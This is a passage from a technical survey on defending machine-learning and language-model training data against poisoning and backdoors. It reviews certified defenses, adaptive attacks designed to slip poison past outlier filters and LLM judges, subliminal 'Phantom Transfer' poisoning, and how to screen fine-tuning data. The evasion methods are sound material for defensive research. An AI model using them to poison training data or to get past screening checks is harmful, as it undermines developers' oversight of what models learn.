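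*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives a different kind of certificate, for the presence of backdoored examples. Its algorithm searches for the model with the lowest loss, where the loss accounts for the changes an attacker could make to an input. This minimum is close to zero if the training set is mostly clean, but is very likely to stay above zero if the set contains many backdoored examples, which reveals the corruption. The guarantee needs more clean examples for more complex classes of models, and it does not limit the damage from poison that remains.

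Other recent certificates apply to the training procedure and need no filter. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a framework for certifying training against poisoning, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies standard, unmodified training. Voting ensembles train separate models on separate parts of the data, so each poisoned example can influence only one vote. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets of the data with random noise in the features, labels and test inputs. Their certificates can cover an attacker who changes both the training data and the test input, as a backdoor attacker does.

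## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

Nobody can compute a useful worst-case bound for most filters, so researchers test them on attacks instead. They usually pick fixed attacks, designed earlier without the filter in mind. The results show how well the filter works if attackers never respond to it. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the filter and designs the poison to pass it.

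*SoK* (2025) reviewed 183 published backdoor defenses and found that researchers had almost never tested them against adaptive attackers, who know how the defense works. Most tests used older attacks in which the poisoned examples have wrong labels, and more than 73% of the defenses had results on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images. *SoK* also re-tested some of the defenses on harder datasets and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, and they performed well below their published claims.

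A filter that works fairly well against one attack can fail after a small change to that attack. In the Enron spam experiment, an older attack raised the classifier's error to only 10.0% when the defender removed the emails with the highest loss. Koh and colleagues then changed the attack so that its emails would have low loss, and the error was at least 23.7% whichever of five filters the defender used.

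### Turning the filter into a constraint

The tester first decides what the attacker knows. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the clean training data and test data and knew the training procedure. Few real attackers know this much, but a filter that withstands such an attacker doesn't depend on keeping this information secret. Recent tests make similar assumptions. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker has all the clean data and knows the model's architecture, but cannot interfere once the defender has received the poisoned dataset.

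The attacker then looks for the most harmful poison that the filter would let through. In the notation used earlier, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\ L(\hat\theta; D_{test}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_p| = \varepsilon |D_c|, \quad D_p \subseteq F_\beta, \quad \beta = B(D_c \cup D_p)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the model the defender trains on the clean and poisoned data together. The first constraint fixes the amount of poison, and the second requires every poisoned example to pass the filter. The third makes the problem circular, because the filter's parameters depend on the poison that has to pass it. The formula also assumes that the filter deletes no clean examples, which keeps the search manageable.

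A full test has six steps.

1. State what the attacker knows and can change.
2. Write the filter's threshold into the attacker's search as a constraint.
3. Search for the most harmful poison, using more than one search method.
4. Run the filter on the mixed data as a real defender would, including fitting its parameters to the poison.
5. Retrain several times on what is left, and measure the attack success rate or test error, along with accuracy on clean inputs.
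6. Repeat the measurements with no filter, and with a non-adaptive version of the same attack.

The comparisons in the last step show whether an attack failed because the filter removed the poison or because the poison had become too weak to work even without the filter.

For a deep network, the search in step 3 is usually too hard to run directly, so the tester attacks the property the filter scores. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes how attackers do this to three detectors. SCAn looks for classes whose internal features form two groups, so the attacker brings the groups closer together. STRIP blends other images into an input and flags it if the prediction stays unusually stable, so the attacker makes predictions on triggered inputs less stable. TeCo looks for inconsistent behavior when an image is degraded in various ways, so the attacker makes it consistent. Similarly, if the filter is a language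 model that reads each training example, the attacker writes poison to pass that filter.

A successful adaptive attack proves that the filter can fail, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the filter is robust, since a better search might have found poison that works.

### Why poison placed close together passes

Koh and colleagues ran the first systematic study of this kind in 2018. They tested the sphere, slab, SVD and nearest-neighbor filters described earlier, and a loss filter, which trains a model on all the data and removes the examples it fits worst. The attacker didn't know which filter the defender would use, so Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately against every attack and judged the attack by the lowest error it caused across the five.

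They divided the filters roughly into two groups. The nearest-neighbor, SVD and loss filters are sensitive, meaning that a few examples can change what they treat as normal. An attacker can get past them by putting the poison in one or two places. As described earlier, six identical points have a fifth-neighbor distance of zero and pass the nearest-neighbor filter, while a tight group can shape the directions that the SVD filter keeps. Grouping the poison also defeats the loss filter. Fitting one odd example barely reduces the total training loss, but if a hundred examples lie in the same place, fitting one fits them all, so training lowers their loss and the filter keeps them.

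Koh and colleagues proved that bunching the poison together doesn't make it less effective against a two-class SVM or logistic regression. If an attacker can produce a model with many different poisoned examples, the attacker can produce the same model with no more poison at just two points, one in each class. The theorem assumes a fixed feasible set that is convex within each class, meaning that any average of points in the same class that pass the filter also passes.

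In an SVM, every poisoned example with a positive label and positive loss pushes the weights in the direction of its features. Ten different examples of this kind therefore give the same total push as ten copies of their average. The average also passes the filter, because the feasible set is convex. Examples with zero loss don't push the weights, so the attacker can leave them out.

Removing exact duplicates is an obvious response, but a little random variation keeps the poisoned examples close together without making them identical.

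### Searching inside the coarser filters

The sphere and slab filters are harder to evade by bunching poisoned points, because they rely on class averages, which 3% poison barely moves. But this also means the feasible set hardly changes during the search, so the attacker can compute it once from the clean data and look for the most harmful points inside it.

Word counts complicate the search because they have to be whole numbers. Suppose the best poisoned email has a count of 0.5 for each of 100 words that are otherwise absent from its class. These words put it at a distance of 5 from the class average. Random rounding turns about 50 of the counts into 1 and the rest into 0, which increases the distance to about 7.1 and may put the email outside the sphere. Koh and colleagues therefore constrained the expected distance after rounding. Without this correction and two other improvements, their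 first attack could not raise the error above 10%.

They developed three ways of searching.

The *influence attack* uses influence functions to estimate how moving a poisoned example would change the test loss. It moves the example in the direction that raises the loss most, then to the nearest point that passes the filter, and repeats. Each step is slow, and the search can get stuck at a poor solution.

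The *KKT attack*, named after a standard set of conditions for an optimum, starts by choosing a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to end up with. Koh and colleagues call its weights *decoy parameters*. The decoy has to have high test error but fairly low loss on the clean training data, since otherwise 3% poison could not make it the best fit. At the end of training, the pushes from all the examples cancel out. Leaving aside regularization, the poison therefore has to satisfy

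$$\nabla L_c(\theta_{decoy}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \nabla \ell(\theta_{decoy}; x, y) = 0$$

Choosing the decoy fixes the first term, so the attacker only has to find feasible examples that cancel it. The attacker doesn't need to retrain the model after every change.

Steinhardt and colleagues computed their worst-case bound with an algorithm that repeatedly adds the feasible example with the highest loss. At low poison rates, this algorithm often chose examples that the final model didn't fit, so they did little harm and the loss filter could remove them. The *min-max attack* improves the algorithm by accepting only examples that would have low loss under the decoy.

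The table gives results with 3% poison. Each error is the lowest across the five filters, and the time is how long the attack took to reach 17% error on Enron.

| Attack | Error on Enron | Error on IMDB | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The attacks did much less damage on the image datasets. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and barely affected MNIST-1-7, in line with the 2017 bound. The min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% on MNIST with all ten digits instead of two.

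The damage on Enron is several times larger than the share of poisoned data, which Koh and colleagues attribute to the loss function. If training could minimize the number of mistakes directly, an attacker who controlled a share $\varepsilon$ of the data could add at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ to the error on the training set, or about 3 percentage points here. But the hinge loss has no upper limit, so training may produce a model that misclassifies many clean emails to avoid a very large loss on a few poisoned ones. Minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard, and a bounded loss could let the attacker steer training into a bad local minimum.

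### When stronger regularization helps the attacker

Regularization adds a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, that discourages large weights and so limits how much any single example can change the model. Koh and colleagues tested it as a defense against poisoning on Enron. They designed the poison for $\lambda = 0.09$ and varied the defender's $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9. With the sphere filter, the error generally rose as regularization became stronger. This filter ignores the model's weights, so it removed the same examples each time, and the change in error must have come from training.

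They explain that a model with small weights cannot fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. Suppose every clean positive example lies at (1, 0) and every clean negative one at (−1, 0). An attacker adds 3% poison, labeled positive, at (−40, 1), and it passes the filter. A linear classifier with weights (1, 41) has no loss on any of these examples, because the second feature is nonzero only for the poison and its large weight offsets the first feature. With a weight penalty of $\lambda = 0.0001$, training finds those weights. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty on a weight of 41 exceeds the loss it would remove, and training settles near (−0.02, 0.25), which gets every clean example wrong. Without the poison, the same penalty would cause no errors.

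Weak regularization isn't a dependable defense either. At $\lambda = 0.009$, error fell below 10% under the influence attack but was still 22% under the min-max attack. Stronger regularization can make the loss filter more effective, because poisoned examples that the model no longer fits have high loss. A defender should therefore run the adaptive test at several values of $\lambda$, with the filter in place.

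### Backdoors that blend in with clean features

Koh and colleagues attacked linear classifiers. In 2022, Qi and colleagues tested clustering and spectral filters on deep networks by designing backdoors that weaken the separation between poisoned and clean examples that those filters rely on.

One kind of adaptive attack makes the trigger a less reliable sign of the attacker's label. Some training images that contain the trigger keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the picture. This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using faint or partial triggers in the training data and a stronger one once the model is in use. The triggers also vary from image to image, which spreads the poisoned examples out and makes them less likely to form a cluster.

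Qi and colleagues tested two attacks on CIFAR-10, one that blends a pattern into the whole image and one that adds small patches. Each attack used 150 mislabeled images, and the table shows the share that each filter removed, averaged over three runs. It leaves out the correctly labeled images with triggers, which cannot plant a backdoor by themselves.

| Filter | Blended, ordinary | Blended, adaptive | Patches, ordinary | Patches, adaptive |
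|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE's results are the clearest evidence that adapting the attack helped it evade the filter. Activation clustering also missed the ordinary versions, so its removal rates of zero aren't evidence that adaptation helped. SPECTRE deletes examples from only one class, and its removal rate of exactly zero suggests that it searched the wrong one.

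After filtering and retraining, the adaptive blended attack succeeded between 62% and 78% of the time, compared with 76.5% without a filter. The patch attack succeeded at least 93% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91.5%.

When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabeled images in the attacks to 1,000, the filters detected many more of them, because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Detection also depended on the scoring network. When that network was VGG-16, spectral signatures removed more than half of the poison from both attacks, although the other three filters still removed none.

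### How much the attacker needs to know

A common objection to these tests is that real attackers know much less. Koh and colleagues therefore tested attackers who guessed the defender's training method wrong. In one test, the defender made a single pass through the data instead of minimizing the training loss exactly. In another, the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter now greatly reduced the damage. The loss filter computes its scores from the trained model, so an attacker who predicts the wrong model also predicts the wrong scores.

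An attacker's uncertainty about the model gives the defender some protection, but the attacker can plan for it. Koh and colleagues suggest that attackers would leave a margin for error by choosing poison with lower loss than they expect to need. Limits on what the attacker can change also help the defender. An attack that only flipped labels did much less damage than attacks that also chose the features.

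The objection is weaker for backdoors. In the attacks by Qi and colleagues, the attacker needs to control a small part of the training set and know roughly how the filters work, which anyone can learn from published papers. The attacker doesn't optimize the poison against a particular model, and the same designs passed most of the filters on three network architectures and three image datasets.

The defender has an advantage in timing, which Qi and colleagues call the "home field" advantage in their work on confusion training. The attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the defender can then choose the network, the training method and the filter. But this helps only if the attacker hasn't prepared for the defender's choice. Koh and colleagues designed their poison to pass any of the five filters the defender might choose.

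### What evasion costs the attacker

Poison that looks more normal may also do less harm. Qi and colleagues measured this in the blended attack by keeping the 150 mislabeled images with the trigger and varying how many correctly labeled images also contained it.

| Correctly labeled images with the trigger | Attack success without a filter | Poison that SPECTRE removed | Attack success after SPECTRE |
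|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Evasion weakened the backdoor, whose success rate without a filter fell from 89.0% to 56.5%. But when the defender used SPECTRE, even the most cautious version of the attack succeeded far more often than the version that didn't try to hide this way. The filter still helped a little, because the attacker had to accept a weaker backdoor and plant more images.

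*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) found a similar tradeoff for a filter that scores images with both the suspect model and CLIP, a public image-text model. The attacker knew the whole defense and varied the trigger's strength. The filter caught most of the images with strong triggers but missed many poisoned images, mostly ones with weak triggers. Weak triggers in the training data can still do harm, because an attacker can use a stronger trigger after training, as Qi and colleagues did.

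Designing poison to evade a defense doesn't always weaken the backdoor. The defense in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* relies on a network learning the backdoor early in training. To simulate an attacker who knows this, the paper's adaptive test used poison meant to slow that learning, with changes too faint for a person to notice. The backdoor still worked 99.99% of the time, but that figure measures the attack's strength, not its success against the defense.

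### Combined and newer filters

A defender can run several filters and remove whatever any of them flags. The poison then has to pass every filter, which leaves the attacker fewer possible poisoned examples to choose from. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes layered defenses as current best practice.

How much it helps to combine filters depends on whether they rely on different properties. Against Koh and colleagues' concentrated poison, the nearest-neighbor and SVD filters added almost nothing to the sphere and slab filters. Qi and colleagues' later tests on CIFAR-10 are more encouraging. SentiNet, which looks for a region of an image that dominates the prediction, caught 94.4% of the adaptive patch poison but only 1.4% of the blended poison. A filter based on image frequencies caught 78.0% of the blended poison. Together, the two filters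 would have caught at least 94% of the patch poison and 78% of the blended poison, with a false positive rate of about 6% at most.

On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, the frequency filter caught a similar share of the blended poison but deleted 34% of the clean images. The attack still succeeded 55.2% of the time after retraining. Combining filters also combines their false positives. Neither attack was designed to evade this pair of filters.

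The same tests cast doubt on how general SPECTRE's failure was. The first study had scored the images with a small network of about 270,000 parameters. With one of 11.2 million parameters, SPECTRE caught 90.2% of the blended poison and 77.8% of the patch poison on CIFAR-10, and both attacks then succeeded less than 4% of the time. But on the traffic signs it caught none of the poison from either attack, which a defender could not have predicted from the CIFAR-10 results.

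Confusion training, which makes a network forget the clean classes while keeping the backdoor, did better. It caught 94% to 98% of the adaptive poison on both datasets, using 2,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10. With only 250, it caught 84.3% of the patch poison and 92.7% of the blended poison, but deleted 17% and 21% of the clean images, respectively. The attacks still failed after retraining, and accuracy stayed above 91%.

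These results are strong, but the attacks were designed against clustering filters and not adapted to confusion training. An attacker who expected confusion training would exploit a different weakness, for example with a trigger closely tied to the real features of the target class. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) argues that defenses keep failing this way because they look for features that a backdoor doesn't need. A tester can check any new filter for this problem by asking whether the attack would still work without the property the filter scores.

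Koh and colleagues doubted that a more sophisticated model of normal data would solve the problem. Even if clean examples follow a bell curve and the defender knows that curve exactly, an attacker can shift the data's statistics substantially with examples that each look normal. The backdoors may still be detectable. When Qi and colleagues used the true poison labels to find the best dividing line between clean and poisoned features, the two groups still differed, though much less than with ordinary attacks. They left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove the remaining difference.

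## Screening fine-tuning data for language models

Activation clustering and the spectral filters look for an unusual group of examples within one class, such as the pictures labeled "deer". A fine-tuning set for a language model has no such classes, only prompts paired with free-text responses, and the prompts can be as different as a request for a story and a request to convert a temperature. There is also no short list of correct labels to check the responses against.

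Fine-tuning sets are usually small, which helps the defender. Most in this section have between about 3,400 and 52,000 examples, few enough to inspect one by one. One of the filters below takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, so it could score 52,000 examples in 17 to 43 minutes. Having another language model read every example is also affordable.

Free-text responses can also reveal some attacks. An attacker who wants the model to produce a certain sentence usually has to put that sentence in the poisoned responses, so they repeat the same words even when the trigger in the prompt is as subtle as a grammatical structure. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoned examples had clearer patterns in their responses than in their prompts.

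### Comparing word frequencies

The simplest filter counts how often each word appears in the suspect set and in a trusted reference set, and divides the first count by the second. A word missing from the reference set gets a count of 1 there, to avoid dividing by zero. Examples containing words with unusually high ratios are suspicious. If the sets are the same size and a trigger appears 500 times in the suspect set and never in the reference set, its ratio is 500, while most ordinary words have ratios near 1.

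Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this filter in *Phantom Transfer*. The basic version used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and responses, as its reference. They set the threshold so that the filter removed 5% of Dolly, another public instruction set. The oracle version's reference was the poisoned dataset's clean counterpart, which a real defender would not have.

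The basic version caught every poisoned example in a published dataset whose trigger is the invented word "BadMagick", and removed no clean ones. But even the oracle version caught nothing in a dataset about Israeli dishes, from research on how narrow training data can change a model's behavior in general. The results also depend on how well the reference data matches the suspect data. If a company compares its customer-service chats with Alpaca, its own product names will have high ratios.

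### Using a language model as a judge

A language model can look for suspicious meaning as well as suspicious words. Draganov and colleagues' basic judge, GPT-5.1-mini, first read up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples and listed any themes that suggested poisoning. It then reviewed the whole dataset and removed the examples that matched those themes. The oracle judge skipped the first step because the researchers told it the attacker's target, how the attack worked and which model had written the data. They also showed it obviously poisoned examples.

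Draganov and colleagues first ran both filters on known attacks as a control.

| Control dataset | Version of the filters | Poison removed by word frequency | Poison removed by the judge | Clean examples removed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagick" backdoor | Basic | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts that give a model Hitler's persona | Oracle | 100% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Oracle | 0% | 100% | 0% |
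| Two sets with messages coded into harmless responses | Oracle | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The coded messages show how much inside information can help a judge. Each of these sets mixed 1,035 coded examples with 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice questions. The larger GPT-5, which had both a description of the attack and the codebook, made no mistakes. A judge without the code would have had little reason to suspect the responses.

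The basic judge is closer to what a real defender could run, and it deleted more clean data. Some of the 6.0% in the first row were objectionable examples without the trigger, so removing them may have been reasonable. But the judge also deleted 7.8% of a dataset that contained no poison. At such rates, most of the examples it deletes will be clean when poison is rare.

The first stage can also miss rare poison. If 250 of 52,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them, which might be enough for the judge to detect a theme. If the attacker had planted only 50, the sample would contain one on average and often none.

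### Clustering the responses

Chen, Zhang and colleagues call their filter RFTC, for reference filtration and TF-IDF clustering. The filter first uses a small reference model to set aside most of the clean data. It then looks for responses that share unusual wording, using TF-IDF, a standard way to weight the words in a text. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in that text but rare in the others.

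1. Give each prompt to a reference model that already does the same task, such as a small translation model.
2. Split the response in the dataset into sentences. For each sentence, compute the share of its two-word sequences that also appear in the reference model's output.
3. Mark the example as suspicious if the lowest share is under 10%. Using the lowest one prevents a long, normal response from hiding one planted sentence.
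4. Convert the suspicious responses to TF-IDF weights and group them with k-means, a generalization of the 2-means algorithm used in activation clustering. Try up to ten clusters, and stop adding clusters when another one barely improves the fit.
5. Treat the most spread-out cluster as clean, and delete all the others.

If an attacker has added "Get out of my way!" to hundreds of translations, all of these examples are suspicious because the reference model never produces that sentence. They form a tight cluster because they share the same words. Clean examples that the reference model translated differently are also suspicious, but they have little in common, so they end up in a looser cluster.

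Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese-English translation datasets and one question-answering dataset. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections or a particular sentence structure, with poison rates of 1% to 5%. In the main tests, RFTC removed at least 95.9% of the poisoned examples and essentially no clean ones, and the attack success rate fell from 80–99% to zero. Translating the prompts into another language and back worked much worse. It removed many of the triggers but left the planted responses, and the attacks still succeeded at least 58% of the time.

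The two stages depend on each other. On samples of 10,000 translations, the reference model alone would have deleted about 15% of the clean examples. Clustering alone deleted 23% to 44% of them at a 1% poison rate, because the poison was too rare to form its own cluster reliably. Together, the two stages deleted no clean examples, although RFTC caught only 65.4% of the rare-word poison in that test.

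RFTC deletes clean examples even when the data contains no poison. It removed 4.7% of one clean translation set, 0.04% of the other and 9.4% of the clean question-answering set, probably because the filter keeps only one cluster of suspicious examples and discards any others, even clean ones.

The method also needs tasks with fairly predictable answers. Two clean translations of a sentence share many word pairs, but two clean stories on the same theme may share almost none, so a reference model would mark nearly every story as suspicious. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers remain difficult to compare. This limitation excludes much of the data developers use to train general-purpose assistants.

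### Measuring how widely a gradient spreads

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example without comparing it with others. It uses the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns internal features into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. This gradient is a matrix that shows how training on the example would change the layer. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the change lies in a few directions for clean examples but spreads over many for poisoned ones.

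1. Compute the output-layer gradient for one example. To save time, keep only the first eighth of its rows and the first eighth of its columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values of this smaller matrix, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$, which measure the size of the change in each direction.
3. Divide each by their total to get the shares $p_1$ to $p_{16}$, and compute the normalized *spectral entropy*:

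$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

4. Draw a smooth curve through the distribution of all the scores. If it has two clear peaks, set the threshold at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, use 0.7.
5. Remove every example that scores above the threshold.

The score is 0 if all the change lies in one direction and 1 if it is split equally among all 16. With four directions, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would give a score of 0.12, and shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would give 0.92.

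The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering sets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, each with 10% poison. The four attacks used triggers ranging from meaningless tokens to prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible. GradSentry removed all the poison in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and no attack succeeded afterwards. It also caught all the poison at rates from 1% to 90%. Filters that rely on clustering did badly when most of the data was poisoned, since they tend to treat the larger group as clean.

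Zhao and colleagues measure detection with the *F1 score*, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are high. F1 was above 97% on three of the datasets but only 70% to 73% on WebQA, where clean and poisoned scores overlapped more. With perfect recall, an F1 of 71.5% means a precision of about 56%, so the filter deleted roughly 270 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. On unpoisoned data, it deleted 10.6% of WebQA and less than 1% of each other dataset.

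Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference in spread to the fact that a poisoned example must both preserve normal behavior and teach the model a new link between trigger and response. Their tests don't rule out a simpler explanation. Every attack added the same phrase to the answer, inviting the user to click a malicious link. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term per token, so a longer answer with an out-of-place ending could spread the gradient over more directions even without a trigger. Testing poisoned examples with answers of normal length and content would show which explanation is right.

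The paper's adaptive test has the same limitation. The attacker knew how the filter worked and added relevant sentences to the prompt and part of the correct answer to the response, but kept the malicious phrase. GradSentry still caught all the poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues caution that a stronger attacker could search directly for text with low spectral entropy, but they did not test this attack.

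### Poison that never mentions its target

*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack of the same name that gives a model a preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom through training text that never mentions that preference. The poisoned responses are short, ordinary answers to Alpaca prompts, such as "Red, blue, yellow" for a request to name the three primary colors. After fine-tuning on such data, a model often names the attacker's target when asked for its favorite religion, president, leader or country.

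Draganov and colleagues ran the filters from their control tests on this poison. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each filter removed.

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge, basic | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

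These rates are no better than the filters' false positive rates on clean data, where the basic word-frequency filter removed 3.6% of examples and the basic judge 7.8%. The deleted examples also suggest the filters were reacting to the wrong things. The word-frequency filter picked out code formatting, and the basic judge flagged harmless requests involving passwords and a credit card number. The oracle judge, which was given the target, deleted examples only faintly associated with it, such as the answer "Tea. Rain." to a request for two liquids in the United Kingdom set.

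Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned models on the filtered data and asked each model 50 versions of the "favorite" question. They also tried a defense in which GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every response and no examples were deleted. The table gives the share of answers that named the exact target. Random removal deleted 10% of the examples.

| Target | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, oracle judge | GPT-4.1, paraphrase | GPT-4.1 Mini, random removal | GPT-4.1 Mini, oracle judge | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrase |
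|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing helped more than the paper's description of "marginal reductions" suggests. It lowered the success rate in seven of the eight cases, by more than two thirds for Reagan on GPT-4.1 Mini. But a defender could not rely on it, because most of the attacks still worked and in the remaining case the rate rose.

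Filters that use internal features did no better. Draganov and colleagues computed features with a general-purpose text encoder and applied activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest, a standard outlier detector. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the attacks still succeeded between 30% and 82% of the time. They then trained a classifier on labeled examples of clean data and all four kinds of poison, which no real defender would have. Its accuracy across the five categories was only about 30%, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing everything it did not classify as clean stopped the Stalin attack, but the other three still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

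### How far the Phantom Transfer results reach

In most of these tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so whatever a filter removed, the remaining data was still 100% poisoned. The attack's success depended on the poison's share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Even a filter that removed half of such a dataset might therefore have done little to stop the attack. The low removal rates are better evidence against the filters than the attack's success rates after retraining are.

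Wholly poisoned data also puts activation clustering and the spectral methods at an unfair disadvantage, because they need a clean majority for comparison. They might do better on a mixture, although the trained classifier nearly failed, which suggests that clean and poisoned text are very hard to tell apart. Draganov and colleagues tested one mixture, a backdoor version in which half of the 50,000 examples were clean. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

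This attack depends on the poisoned share of the fine-tuning data, so it is less practical than the backdoors that need only about 250 documents. An attacker who supplies an entire fine-tuning set can use it, but one who contributes a few examples to a large collection probably can't. A developer who draws on many independent sources and limits each one's contribution should be safer, though this is an inference from the mixing experiment.

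Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human review. The examples looked harmless to them, but a reviewer who read hundreds together might notice a pattern in tone or word choice. They also tested only datasets of short responses. They recommend auditing the trained model as well as the data, because the filters did so badly.

### Poison among crowdsourced contributions

Small amounts of poison can pass these filters too. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes a model on conversations contributed by its users. A malicious contributor adds examples that make the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. In one test on math problems, adding 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones let the attacker recover 8.4% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

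Furukawa and Oprea ran three text anomaly detectors on this mixture, applying each to the prompts, the responses and the two together. They set each threshold to flag 2% of the examples, the true poison rate, which a defender would not normally know. They also had a language model judge whether each example was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy. The table gives each method's best result by F1 score.

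| Method | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD, which learns what normal text looks like | Responses | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| DATE, which trains a model to spot altered text | Prompts | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
| SIK, which looks for isolated text features | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Language-model judge | Both | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |

Even CVDD missed about 61% of the poisoned examples, and it found none when applied only to the prompts. The judge's precision was slightly below the roughly 2% expected from random removal. This is unsurprising because the poisoned examples were relevant and harmless, and the judge's instructions didn't describe the attack.

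CVDD probably did best on responses because some poisoned responses were math questions, whereas clean ones were solutions. A rule that flagged questions in place of answers might have caught far more, but a defender would have to know to write it. Furukawa and Oprea did not retrain the model on the filtered data. Removing 39 of the 100 poisoned examples would probably not have been enough, since 61 would remain and the recovery rate in the math test was still 8.8% with only 50.

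### Which attacks screening stops

Current filters are good at catching poison that repeats something unusual, such as an invented trigger word or a sentence that does not belong in the response. Many published backdoors do this, and checking for it takes little compute. A developer can start by checking word frequencies, use RFTC for tasks with predictable answers, and add GradSentry if it can run the model it plans to fine-tune.

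A language-model judge can catch subtler poisoned examples if its instructions describe the attack closely enough. It is therefore most useful against known attacks, and its instructions need updating as researchers publish new attacks. Against an unfamiliar attack, it screens for examples that look harmful in general, which is why the basic judge deleted password requests and kept nearly all the poisoned examples.

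Screening does not reliably stop attacks in which each poisoned example is a reasonable response to a reasonable prompt. In *Phantom Transfer*, giving the judge a full description of the attack did not help, because single examples contained almost nothing for it to recognize. Limiting each contributor's share could weaken that attack, but not the one on crowdsourced data, which worked with about 1% of the training set poisoned. The published tests of RFTC and GradSentry cover neither attack. Both filters did well against planted phrases, but they may not catch poison that lacks one.

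## What ordinary curation of web text removes and lets through

A developer can have a language model read every example in a fine-tuning set, but a pretraining corpus may contain billions of web documents. Developers already filter this text before training, a process they call curation, because much of the web is spam, menus and copies of other pages. Like the filters described so far, each step scores documents and removes those beyond a threshold, but the scores measure quality instead of suspicion. Two studies from 2026 tested whether curation also removes poison.

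### From a web crawl to training text

Most public pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, documents a typical curation pipeline. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) explains why FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens, uses many of the same steps.

1. Extract the main text from each page's HTML code. Developers use this step to drop menus, headers, footers and advertisements, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).
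2. Drop pages whose addresses are on a blocklist, mainly spam and pornography.
3. Apply simple rules to the text. Olmo 3's rules remove documents that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves or include common spam phrases.
4. Identify the language with a small classifier. FineWeb keeps a document if the classifier gives English a score of at least 0.65.
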